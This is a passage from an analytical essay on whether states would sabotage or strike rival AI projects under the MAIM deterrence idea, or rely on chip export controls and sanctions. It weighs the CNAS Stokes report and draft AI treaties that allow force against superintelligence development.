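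MIRI argues that this part of the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't detect, and it may not be able to detect one without inspections. MIRI thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening things not clearly linked to dangerous AI, which amounts to blackmail.

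States can partly escape this circle by starting with ordinary spying. Spies may learn enough to support a crude threat, such as one against an enormous new data centre that a government refuses to explain, and the threat might then win better access. This is harder for the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja favour, since a recursion could take place in a data centre that looks unchanged from outside.

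The least familiar proposal is that states should leave their own projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI development in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks's post prioritises security against terrorists and insiders over security against superpowers, which he considers much harder and arguably much less important. Delaney goes further, suggesting that supporters of the standoff should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can watch and hack a project has less reason to bomb it. Governments would be asking their own companies to stay vulnerable to a foreign military, which seems hard to defend to voters or shareholders.

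### A forecast and a recommendation

The paper makes one claim about what states will do and another about what they should do. Delaney calls these "descriptive MAIM" and "normative MAIM" and thinks that some critics have confused them. The descriptive claim is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep any one state from building superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that a slow, joint approach to superintelligence, under continued threat of sabotage, is the safest likely path.

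The authors have added to the confusion by using the name MAIM inconsistently. In March 2025, they wrote that rivals' fear already created a dynamic similar to MAD, and called that dynamic MAIM. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja described the default as "unstructured preemption", which the proposals would turn into "a more stable deterrence dynamic, namely MAIM". In that essay, the name mainly refers to the remedy. One LessWrong reader who admired the paper complained that it argued for things its authors wanted while also presenting them as inevitable.

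The wording of the forecast also changed. The executive summary of the first version said that states trying to secure their survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The expert version, which Hendrycks and colleagues last revised on 14 April 2025, says that states "may threaten to sabotage" them. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, said that rivals "would likely threaten or employ preventive sabotage".

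If states only threaten sabotage, and the threats work, no sabotage takes place. Rivals leaving each other's data centres alone would therefore count against the first wording, which predicts sabotage, but could be a complete success under the second, which predicts only threats. The second wording is also harder to disprove, because an observer who sees no attacks can't easily tell whether threats prevented them or nobody made any threats. The expert version still includes the stronger claim, since its abstract says rivals meet a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage".

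The authors' confidence also varies. Both summaries use the word "may". TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed presenting the idea to general readers, says that MAIM will probably become the default as nations become aware of it. Hendrycks and Khoja make the strongest claim, that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and don't cooperate. None of these statements establishes that states would escalate to missile strikes.

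A reader can accept the forecast but reject the recommendation. Delaney imagines three outcomes: a conflict over AI that turns into nuclear war, a negotiated joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China doesn't interrupt. Someone who fears nuclear war above all, or who thinks a future dominated by the United States would be much better than a shared one, might prefer the third. Delaney says such a person should want the United States to harden its data centres and promise severe retaliation, almost the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues advise. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly escape control without a long pause might accept some strikes to get one.

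### Where economic pressure fits

The ladder does not include sanctions. Economic tools appear mostly in the strategy's nonproliferation part, which aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. Hendrycks and colleagues want stricter enforcement of export controls, larger penalties for breaking them, and records of who owns each advanced chip. In his post, Hendrycks distinguishes nonproliferation from efforts to stop powerful states from getting or using computing power, which he calls "worth considering" but outside the paper's focus. He reasons that powerful states can deter one another, while terrorists are much harder to deter.

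This division makes sense as a way to organise a strategy. Even rivals may want to keep chips from terrorists, just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material. But it means the paper doesn't compare the two main ways of restraining a great power. Its warning that treaties will fail "without the threat of force" comes closest, but it doesn't explain why economic penalties for breaking a treaty would be too weak.

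So the paper mostly assumes that sanctions would fail against a great power. Its case rests on comparing action against a rival's project with doing nothing while the rival wins. But force can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than sanctions, as the threshold model showed. Hendrycks and colleagues could argue that a recursion would move too fast for sanctions, but they would also have to show that sanctions imposed years earlier would have failed.

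MIRI's alternative would draw the red line well before automated research, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of computing power into large data centres. Governments could monitor and block these more easily, although the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Advanced chips are also where export controls already operate. MIRI asks why, beyond such controls, nobody yet seems to be threatening or sabotaging rivals to stop AI progress. One possible answer is that governments don't yet believe the stakes are decisive. Another is that they partly believe it but still prefer economic tools, which would be more awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues.

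### Putting a number on the forecast

Delaney's estimate of about 25% is the product of the probabilities he gives to three premises: that China would expect near-total disempowerment (70%), that it would then delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and that the United States would back down (60%). Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would no longer be a great power. For simplicity, he takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but he thinks the same logic could apply if the roles were reversed or Russia took China's place. He treats the premises as "largely independent", but also says that China will be less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. These statements are in tension, so the 25% estimate may not hold.

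Delaney can multiply his figures if they are the conditional probabilities he says they are. The chance that three things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, however strongly they depend on one another. He states the second and third premises as conditional, so he doesn't need to assume independence.

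The last 60% may reflect how cautious Americans are in general, without considering that China has just attacked. If so, the chance that China acts and the United States then backs down could be anywhere from 14% to 42%, depending on how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Washington would back down, and that China can partly tell whether it would. China acts 80% of the time against a government that would yield and 30% of the time against one that wouldn't, which still averages 60%. The overall chance is now 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. China's caution makes the forecast more likely to come true, because China mostly attacks when it expects to succeed.

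Other connections would lower the figure. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive might drive China to attack, but it would also make Washington more reluctant to give up superintelligence. Delaney himself raises the possibility that an attack on American soil could strengthen the hawks. If the United States would back down only 40% of the time after a real attack, the figure falls to about 17%.

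The estimate also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best, where Washington foresees sabotage and never races, so China has no reason to act. The second premise would then be false, yet the threat would still have held the United States back, as Delaney forecasts. He notes that Washington might choose this course, but his multiplication gives it no weight. On the other hand, the 25% includes cyberattacks and quiet sabotage as well as missiles, so using it as the chance of open strikes over AI would overstate what he believes.

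An earlier version of the argument appears in Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and relies on two preferences. China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. If both governments had these preferences and knew it, China could make a credible threat and the United States would give way. If China had its preference but the United States did not, the threat could lead to the war that both would like to avoid.

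### If stopping costs as much as being stopped

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that halting hurts a state about as much as being sabotaged. If so, a state may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

Some simple terms show how far this objection reaches. Let V be the value to the target of succeeding, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and K the cost of trying. If halting is worth nothing, the target does better to carry on whenever

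(1 − q) × V > K

With V at 200 and K at 50, sabotage has to work 75% of the time before the target is willing to stop. Raising V to 1,000 raises that threshold to 95%. Higher stakes therefore require more reliable sabotage, but MIRI thinks sabotage would usually cause only delay. An extra penalty could make up for less reliable sabotage. At V = 1,000 and q = 0.9, the target would stop if being caught brought a penalty of more than about 56 on top of losing the project. But such a penalty is punishment, which is on the ladder's most dangerous rung.

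But Rehman and colleagues are too quick to treat the two losses as equal. The proposal is to stop bids for dominance and leave ordinary AI alone. A state that halts at the red line could keep its chatbots, chip factories and other data centres, some of which an attack might destroy. In the second example, if what it keeps is worth 60, stopping is better than carrying on even when sabotage works only 90% of the time and brings no extra penalty. This holds only if the rival stops too, because a state that halts alone still risks domination, and keeping its ordinary AI would do little to make up for that.

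Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They say gradually harsher measures would steer a determined rival away from the riskiest methods, make it spend on protection, and show that the other side was serious. If the rival still refused to negotiate, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions. They also doubt that a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response.

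This reply is weakest on protection. Hendrycks and Khoja count the cost of hardening as a benefit because it slows the rival, yet they also say that a secret and heavily hardened race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. Moving computers into bunkers costs a rival money, but it also makes the rival harder to watch and harder to stop without a heavy attack. The threat meant to make the race safer could therefore lead to the secret, hardened race they warn about.

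Hendrycks and Khoja's last claim, that no state would race at all costs, is a prediction about leaders' resolve, and it is in tension with the rest of their theory. They expect states to risk a great deal to avoid domination. A state that sees its own AI project as its only protection might take the same risks to keep it.

### A threat that comes before the act

Under MAD, each nuclear power keeps enough weapons safe, on submarines for example, to destroy the other even after being hit first. Striking first therefore gains nothing, and the threat of retaliation succeeds as long as nobody ever carries it out. Under MAIM, rivals act before any attack, sabotaging a project because they fear what it will produce. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme rather than to retaliation.

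Mazarr thinks that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In his account, peace held because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM would make the first strike a policy. Progress towards superintelligence is also not a definite event like a nuclear launch, which leaves much more room for error over when to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the rules of MAD, a different kind of deterrence. They say that MAD survived although reality strained its assumptions, and that they drew the parallel only to help explain their idea. MAIM doesn't need a protected force for retaliation. Nor does the victim need to know who was responsible, because the risk of anonymous sabotage can also discourage a project.

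MAIM's proponents are right that a plan can fail to resemble MAD and still work. But anonymous sabotage is a poor way to communicate rising alarm, which they also expect it to do. If engineers mistake a sabotaged training run for a software fault, they learn nothing about a rival's red lines. The covert steps on the escalation ladder can slow a project without anyone knowing, or they can send a warning if the victim works out who was responsible, but they can't do both at once.

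MAD and MAIM both rely on vulnerability. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that could stop retaliation might be tempted to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want to discourage states from burying their data centres. But MAD left cities exposed while many of the weapons were safe, whereas MAIM requires the AI project itself to stay exposed, even though its owner may see it as the key to national survival.

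Mazarr would protect the projects instead. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI development, monitor it closely, avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse and defend their own systems. Each would also keep the ability to retaliate, which he considers the real source of nuclear peace. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. His plan also depends on AI advancing gradually enough that neither side sees defeat approaching. He concedes that a single clear threshold that confronted leaders with the prospect of strategic defeat could change the situation.

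## Why might economic coercion remain the main tool?

Even if countries promised to leave each other's AI projects alone, as Mazarr wants, Washington could still block chip sales to China. People who expect governments to stick to such measures may well agree that the stakes are high. They can argue that economic pressure costs far less than an attack and can achieve some of the same results because so few companies can make advanced AI chips.

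### Slowing a rival without attacking it

An export ban leaves the target's buildings, staff and territory untouched, and its leaders have months to protest, bargain or find another supplier. If they saw missiles heading for a data centre, they might have only minutes to guess what else was coming. Between nuclear powers, this difference is probably the strongest argument for economic tools, and it is why the threshold model gave force a much higher cost than sanctions.

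Economic measures also allow small steps. A government can ban only the fastest chips, license some customers and refuse others, or change the limits every year. If it finds that it misjudged the rival's project, it can lift the ban, having lost some sales and goodwill, but it can't undo deaths caused by an attack on a data centre.

A government can also bargain with a ban by offering to lift it. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) gives Libya as an example. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, handed over the suspects in the Pan Am airliner bombing and later gave up his weapons programmes, partly in return for promised relief from sanctions.

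Some economic measures work even if the target never gives in. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reserves "sanctions" for measures that hurt a country's economy so that its government will change course. He calls it a strategic embargo when a state withholds particular critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in a rival's military strength. American limits on AI chips are closer to a strategic embargo.

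An embargo on these chips is unusually practical because few firms supply the technology. *2028* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, credits it to a small group of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China has no access to those machines and can't yet make high-bandwidth memory, another essential part, at scale. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

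Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that these restrictions hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* supports the main point but attributes the shortage to both American export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Part of the gap would therefore remain even if Washington lifted every restriction, and nobody knows exactly how much of it the controls cause.

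If the computing power behind the best models quadruples every year, which is near its recent pace, a country with one eleventh of its rival's computing power would be about 21 months behind. This rough estimate is compatible with Anthropic's belief that firm action could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

But the elevenfold figure compares whole industries. If four American companies shared 11 units of computing power equally and each put a third of its share into its largest training run, each run would use about 0.9 units. A government with one unit could match that by giving nearly all of it to one project, leaving little for experiments or for serving users. Most governments wouldn't accept that for long, but one that believed its survival was at stake might. High stakes could therefore weaken chip denial as well as sanctions meant to punish.

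### Leaks, substitutes and retaliation

A country that tightens its chip export limits in stages gives buyers time to stock up, but stockpiles lose value quickly. If the best models need four times as much computing power each year, chips that could train a leading model today would provide only a quarter of what is needed a year from now.

New chips also reach China despite the controls. Anthropic reports that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Chinese companies can use restricted chips without importing them, too. Anthropic cites a Financial Times finding that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, and notes that American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close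 this gap in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November on data centres abroad targets the same practice.

Chip limits can't directly prevent the copying of AI models. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies, collecting the models' answers in bulk and training their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Distillation still requires some chips, so Anthropic expects tighter limits to hamper it too.

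A shortage of chips has pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each one. Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology who testified to a House committee in April 2026, described models that use only part of their network for each piece of text. He also described a design from DeepSeek, since adopted by other Chinese developers, that reduces the computation needed to relate each word to the words before it. Anthropic argues that finding such improvements takes a lot of computing power, so the side with more chips will find more.

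How much efficiency gains matter depends on what the government imposing the chip ban fears. If it fears a rival's dominance, it cares about keeping its lead, and American companies can use the same published methods to do that. But if it fears losing control of AI, it cares whether anyone can build a dangerous system. Each efficiency gain lowers the number of chips needed to build one, so a ban only delays that.

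*America's AI Strategy*, an April 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, describes American export controls as having "diminishing effectiveness". Both this and the figures on Huawei can be right, because China may fall further behind in making chips while it gets better at renting, smuggling and doing without them.

The target can also restrict its own exports. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, Beijing began requiring export licences for several of them, and some foreign car makers soon had to halt production. In October it announced much broader controls. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, Beijing suspended the new controls for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export bans to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

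So the United States gave up some of its economic pressure because China could retaliate with its own. That threat limits how far sanctions can go and makes the harsher embargo considered in the threshold model more damaging to the United States than it looks. But it is a poor argument for force, since China would presumably also stop selling rare earths if attacked.

### How often sanctions have worked

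Chip controls are too recent to have much of a record, but researchers have counted the results of older sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues collected 174 cases from 1914 to 2000, which gave 204 results because some cases had more than one goal or target. They gave each result two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a result as a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9.

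A case therefore needs at least a 3 on both scales to count as a success. If the sender got everything it wanted but sanctions contributed little, the case scores 4 × 2 = 8 and counts as a failure for sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues stress that a score of 9 means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the sender partly achieved. By this generous standard, 70 of the 204 cases succeeded.

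| Goal of the sanctions | Cases | Succeeded | Average years, successes | Average years, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 51% | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Regime change or democratisation | 80 | 31% | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Weakening a rival's military | 29 | 31% | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 30% | 3.7 | 9.8 |
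| All | 204 | 34% | 4.4 | 8.4 |

Stopping an AI project most resembles weakening a rival's military, a goal that economic coercion achieved in fewer than a third of attempts. The successes took more than six years on average, and ChatGPT is only four years old. This record may understate the effect of chip controls, because an embargo begins to slow a project as soon as shipments stop, long before anyone could declare it a success. But a government that needs to stop a project completely within two years would have little reason, based on this record, to expect economic coercion to work.

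Washington has also introduced its chip controls gradually, which Hufbauer and colleagues advise against. They found that sanctions did better when senders imposed them quickly and at full strength, because a slow tightening gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its public. Excluding the extreme case of Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national product, against 1.6% for failures. The American limits arrived in stages from 2022 onwards because the allies that make chipmaking equipment had to agree to go along, which takes time.

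China is a hard target in other respects. Hufbauer and colleagues warn that senders should expect less from sanctions on very large states that are strong, stable, hostile and autocratic. In their data the sender's economy was typically about 105 times as large as the target's, whereas the American economy is less than twice as large as China's. Relative size did little to predict success within their sample, but the sample contains few contests between near equals. The nearest parallel is the Cold War embargo that the United States and its allies coordinated through a committee called CoCom, which Hufbauer and colleagues cite as a case where close cooperation did not guarantee success.

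Pape thinks even 34% is far too high. He went back to the 1990 edition of the same study, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and asked whether sanctions had worked without help from force. He judged that force, used directly or indirectly, settled 18 of the 40. In 8 more he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Another 6 weren't cases of sanctions by his definition, and 3 were too unclear to judge. That leaves 5 successes in 115 cases, or about 4%.

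Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions when they helped, even in campaigns that relied mainly on military power, while Pape credits them only when they succeeded on their own. Pape's test is the right one for someone who hopes sanctions can replace force, and by that test their record is bad. But Pape did not compare sanctions with force, as he acknowledges, so his 4% success rate can't show that a government would have done better by attacking. He also excluded embargoes meant to deny a country goods, so the figure is little help in judging an attempt to keep chips out of China.

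Later counts haven't been much more favorable to sanctions. The edition with 174 cases, published a decade after Pape's article, still put the success rate at 34%. The Global Sanctions Data Base, a larger collection that first covered 1950 to 2016, shows that success became more common until 1995 and has become less common since.

The totals in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* mix serious attempts with symbolic ones. A co-author's essay in Cato Unbound, an online journal, gives the example of President Reagan's sanctions after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Officials had little hope that such sanctions would change Soviet policy. The sanctions may have satisfied public anger, but that doesn't count as a success. The totals can also miss threats that worked before the sender imposed anything. Both problems make sanctions look less effective than a determined sender might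 find them, but correcting for either could not raise the 34% success rate enough for governments to rely on sanctions when survival is at stake.

### Why adversaries hold out

States give in to sanctions from friends more often than to sanctions from enemies. In the cases Hufbauer and colleagues collected, sanctions succeeded 46% of the time when sender and target had been on cordial terms, 33% when relations were neutral, and 19% when they were antagonistic. Seven of the 9 successes against antagonists also involved force or the threat of force, and 4 of those 7 come from the Second World War.

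In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner explained why states threaten sanctions most readily against their adversaries. States that expect to clash again count each other's gains partly as their own losses, and they worry that giving in once will invite further demands.

Suppose that if the target gives in, it loses 10 and the sender gains 10, while under sanctions the target loses 15 and the sender loses 5. If the two are friends who consider only their own losses, the target would rather give in and lose 10 than be sanctioned and lose 15. The sender would rather not carry out its threat, because it would lose 5 and gain nothing, but if the target believes the threat, it gives in.

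Now suppose the two are adversaries, and each counts four fifths of the other's loss as its own gain and four fifths of the other's gain as its own loss. If the target gives in, it loses 10 directly and counts the sender's gain of 10 as a further loss of 8, for a total of 18. If it resists, it loses 15 to the sanctions but counts the sender's loss of 5 as a gain of 4, for a net loss of 11. The target therefore holds out. The sender loses 5 by imposing sanctions but values the target's loss of 15 at 12. It comes out 7 ahead, so it imposes sanctions eagerly even though it gets no concession.

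On these invented numbers, economic coercion could remain the main tool because, between adversaries, a sender can gain from sanctions even when they don't change the target's behaviour. It therefore has little reason to drop them. US chip controls are worth having if they harm China more than they harm the United States, even if China never renounces advanced AI, so Washington can keep them in place for years.

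The paradox should be sharper in AI than in most disputes. A government that asks a rival to halt its most advanced AI work is asking it to give up power, which each side values mainly because the other might get it. An embargo doesn't need the rival's consent, but it loses one of the advantages of economic pressure. If Washington names no limit on AI development that would lead it to lift the controls, Beijing can't end them by accepting one, so the possibility of lifting them doesn't encourage restraint.

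### What governments have done

Leaders talk as if AI could decide which country dominates. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In his administration's July 2025 AI plan, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

American policy on chips has been less consistent. The Biden administration imposed the first sweeping controls in October 2022. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay in the Cairo Review, attributes them to a shift in Washington's worries from the misuse of AI in general to the possibility that China would reach AGI first. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with earlier limits, and a few months later it allowed them again. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the US government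 received a quarter of the proceeds. Eleven months later the Commerce Department tightened its limits again.

Officials who defended the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. That strategy suits a long commercial rivalry, but it makes little sense for a government that expects the next few years to decide which country survives as a great power. Such a government would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to win for a share of the revenue.

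The easing also bears on MIRI's question of why nobody seems to be sabotaging rivals to stop AI progress. Governments that believed the stakes were decisive but preferred economic tools would use those tools as hard as they could. Washington loosened them, which suggests that its leaders did not yet see the stakes that way or did not think these chips mattered much. Their restraint so far is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they came to share the beliefs of Hendrycks and colleagues.

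Diplomacy has accompanied the economic pressure but not replaced it. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Their governments agreed on a dialogue in September, but neither it nor the Shenzhen understanding limits what either country may build.

Anthropic's essay is better evidence on how people who do believe in very high stakes might behave. The company expects transformative AI, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028. It sketches one future in which the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead and write the rules for AI, and another in which China has nearly caught up and uses AI for repression and for breaking into other countries' infrastructure. It thinks the opportunity to secure the lead may soon close. It asks for tighter control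 of chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking tools, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. None of its proposals involves sabotage or force.

An American AI company can't order a missile strike, and it would have good commercial reasons not to suggest one. The United States is also ahead in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage mainly from a state that fears losing, and a state that is winning can achieve a lot by denying its rival supplies. An American company's preference for export controls is therefore weak evidence of what Americans would want if China took the lead.

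Anthropic considers whether being shut out would push China to make its own chips or find more efficient methods, but not whether it would provoke an attack. It believes a large American lead would deter aggression and give Washington leverage in talks on AI safety. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the prospect of such a lead would provoke sabotage. Fearon's commitment problem supports their worry, since if China expected to be two years behind in 2028, it would have a reason to act before then. Anthropic's best reply is its claim that AI competition has no finish line, because a rival that expects the competition to continue has less reason to risk everything now.

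China is therefore the better test, since it is behind and under pressure. No state, including China, has been publicly documented sabotaging a rival's AI project to slow it down. Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to publicise hostile acts, accuses Chinese companies of smuggling and copying but does not accuse China of sabotaging American training runs. Copying may itself be a reason for restraint, because a developer that trains its models on American models' answers would lose a source of progress if those models disappeared.

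China may also not see the contest as decisive. In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that a government at war will treat commercial data centres as targets, but they were part of an existing war and are not known to have been an attempt to slow a rival's AI development.

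The lack of publicly known attacks is stronger evidence against open attacks than against covert ones. Nobody could hide a missile strike on a leading AI company's data centre, but a sabotaged training run can look like a software fault, and a company that discovered the sabotage might not want its investors to know. Even though the Black Tom explosion was visible across New York, a commission did not hold Germany responsible until 23 years later.

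### What CNAS recommended

In late August 2026, Stokes's report brought the choice between economic pressure and force into the news. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, asked what the United States and China would do if AGI were imminent or already existed. He did not predict whether or when it would arrive, and he called his analysis "informed speculation". He considered five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries, through economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and knock-on political effects. He then went through the choices each government would face, from when both are still pursuing AGI to when both have it.

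One of Stokes's nine recommendations, economic denial, applies now. He says the US government should make sure that American resources and technology don't help China develop AI. He also recommends a scenario exercise on a possible American intervention against a Chinese AGI project, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. The rest concern diplomacy with allies and China, tracking progress towards AGI, balancing short- and long-term investments, cushioning AGI's effects on society, and competing with authoritarian digital infrastructure abroad, and none of the nine calls for bombing.

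Stokes brings up bombing when he discusses what a state that has fallen behind might do. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that such a state could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not bring large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, he adds that bombing would cross a major threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

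Much of the coverage presented this list of options as a proposal. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* replaced the "could" with a "should" and reported that Stokes wanted the United States to try sabotage and, if that failed, to escalate rapidly. According to Dir.bg's headline, he urged the United States to bomb Chinese data centres if it lost the AI race. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), repeated the claim. Wilkins's headline is more accurate, because Stokes does want officials to consider strikes. But Wilkins also wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, when Stokes assumed it only for the sake of argument.

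The military option in the coverage does come from Stokes, who includes preventive strikes before China has developed AGI among the measures that the government should examine. At an online event after publication, he said that agencies such as the Defense Department should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such strikes. He also wants them to work out which facilities they would hit and with what weapons, while weighing the risk of a general war. The exercise he recommends would test when and how to intervene, but the recommendation does not mention whether to. Rehearsing an option may make it seem more natural to officials, although a realistic exercise could just as easily put them off by showing how badly an attack might end.

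Most of the argument in Washington is still about trade. In a collection of its work published on 2 September, CNAS (2026) describes a debate over how, or even whether, to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, treated the report as a threat. It likened talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warned that such ideas could become official policy. A state newspaper has reasons to make an American think tank look aggressive. But the editorial also presents the strikes as the next stage of "technology containment", a campaign in which it includes American pressure on Chinese technology. If Chinese leaders see chip controls and missiles as two stages of one policy, each new export rule may look to them like a step towards an attack. That would weaken the main advantage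 of economic pressure over force, which is that the target can tell them apart.

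## Where do proposed AI treaties and international law place the use of force?

The Chinese editorial about Stokes's report treated chip controls and missiles as two stages of one policy. Some campaigners against superintelligence do propose such a sequence and want governments to agree to it. They mostly fear losing control of AI, so they would apply it to any country that kept building, including the United States.

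### What the proposals would allow

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early attempt at a full treaty text, borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither treaty gives members a right to attack a violator. Under the chemical convention, members can demand an explanation, send inspectors, recommend joint penalties, and refer the most serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

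*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could make the state give up AI hardware, "call for sanctions" or "recommend Parties take Protective Actions".

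Under Article XII, Protective Actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips, and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". A member may act alone, without waiting for the Council's recommendation, on "credible evidence" that anyone, inside the agreement or outside it, is breaking the rules in order to build superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. It must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions. The Council reviews each action only after it has been taken.

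Scher and colleagues don't define credible evidence, and much of it would come from the members' own spies. Inspectors could measure whether a training run had passed the limit, but Article XII also requires that the work be aimed at superintelligence. A company that trained another chatbot the size of R1 would break the limit without meeting that condition. The attacking government would have to judge the other side's purpose, perhaps from intelligence it could not show anyone, and the Council could find that judgment wrong only after the data centre had been destroyed.

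Most arms-control treaties do not state this kind of threat explicitly. Scher and colleagues do because they think deterrence is "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and that clear conditions would help prevent abuse. They also admit that no treaty text can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. A member could leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. It could still be attacked afterwards if it pursued superintelligence.

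*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a wider public by their MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Its companion website includes a nearly identical version of *Article XII*, which also requires the Council to report its reviews to a conference of all the members. Another page on the site, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, argues that hardly any leader who understood the danger would want to cheat. A leader who saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death might, and if that leader kept going despite international pressure, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required". The page accepts going to war if the other country escalates. It relies on an alliance of world powers to change the leader's mind, which is plausible if the leader runs a small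 state, but less so if the leader runs the United States or China, because the alliance would then lack one of its most powerful members.

A third proposal would create a coalition of middle powers, without assuming that either superpower will cooperate at first. The coalition would start work once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people, a threshold the European Union and India together would just about meet. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and imports of AI services. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, they would jointly escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

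| Text | Order of steps | What triggers force | Who decides on force | Is force allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Explanation, inspection, joint penalties, referral to the UN | Nothing in the convention | The Security Council | Only if the Council authorises it |
| Scher and colleagues | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, appeal to the Security Council, then Protective Actions | Credible evidence of prohibited work towards superintelligence | Any member, with a review afterwards | Yes, as a last resort |
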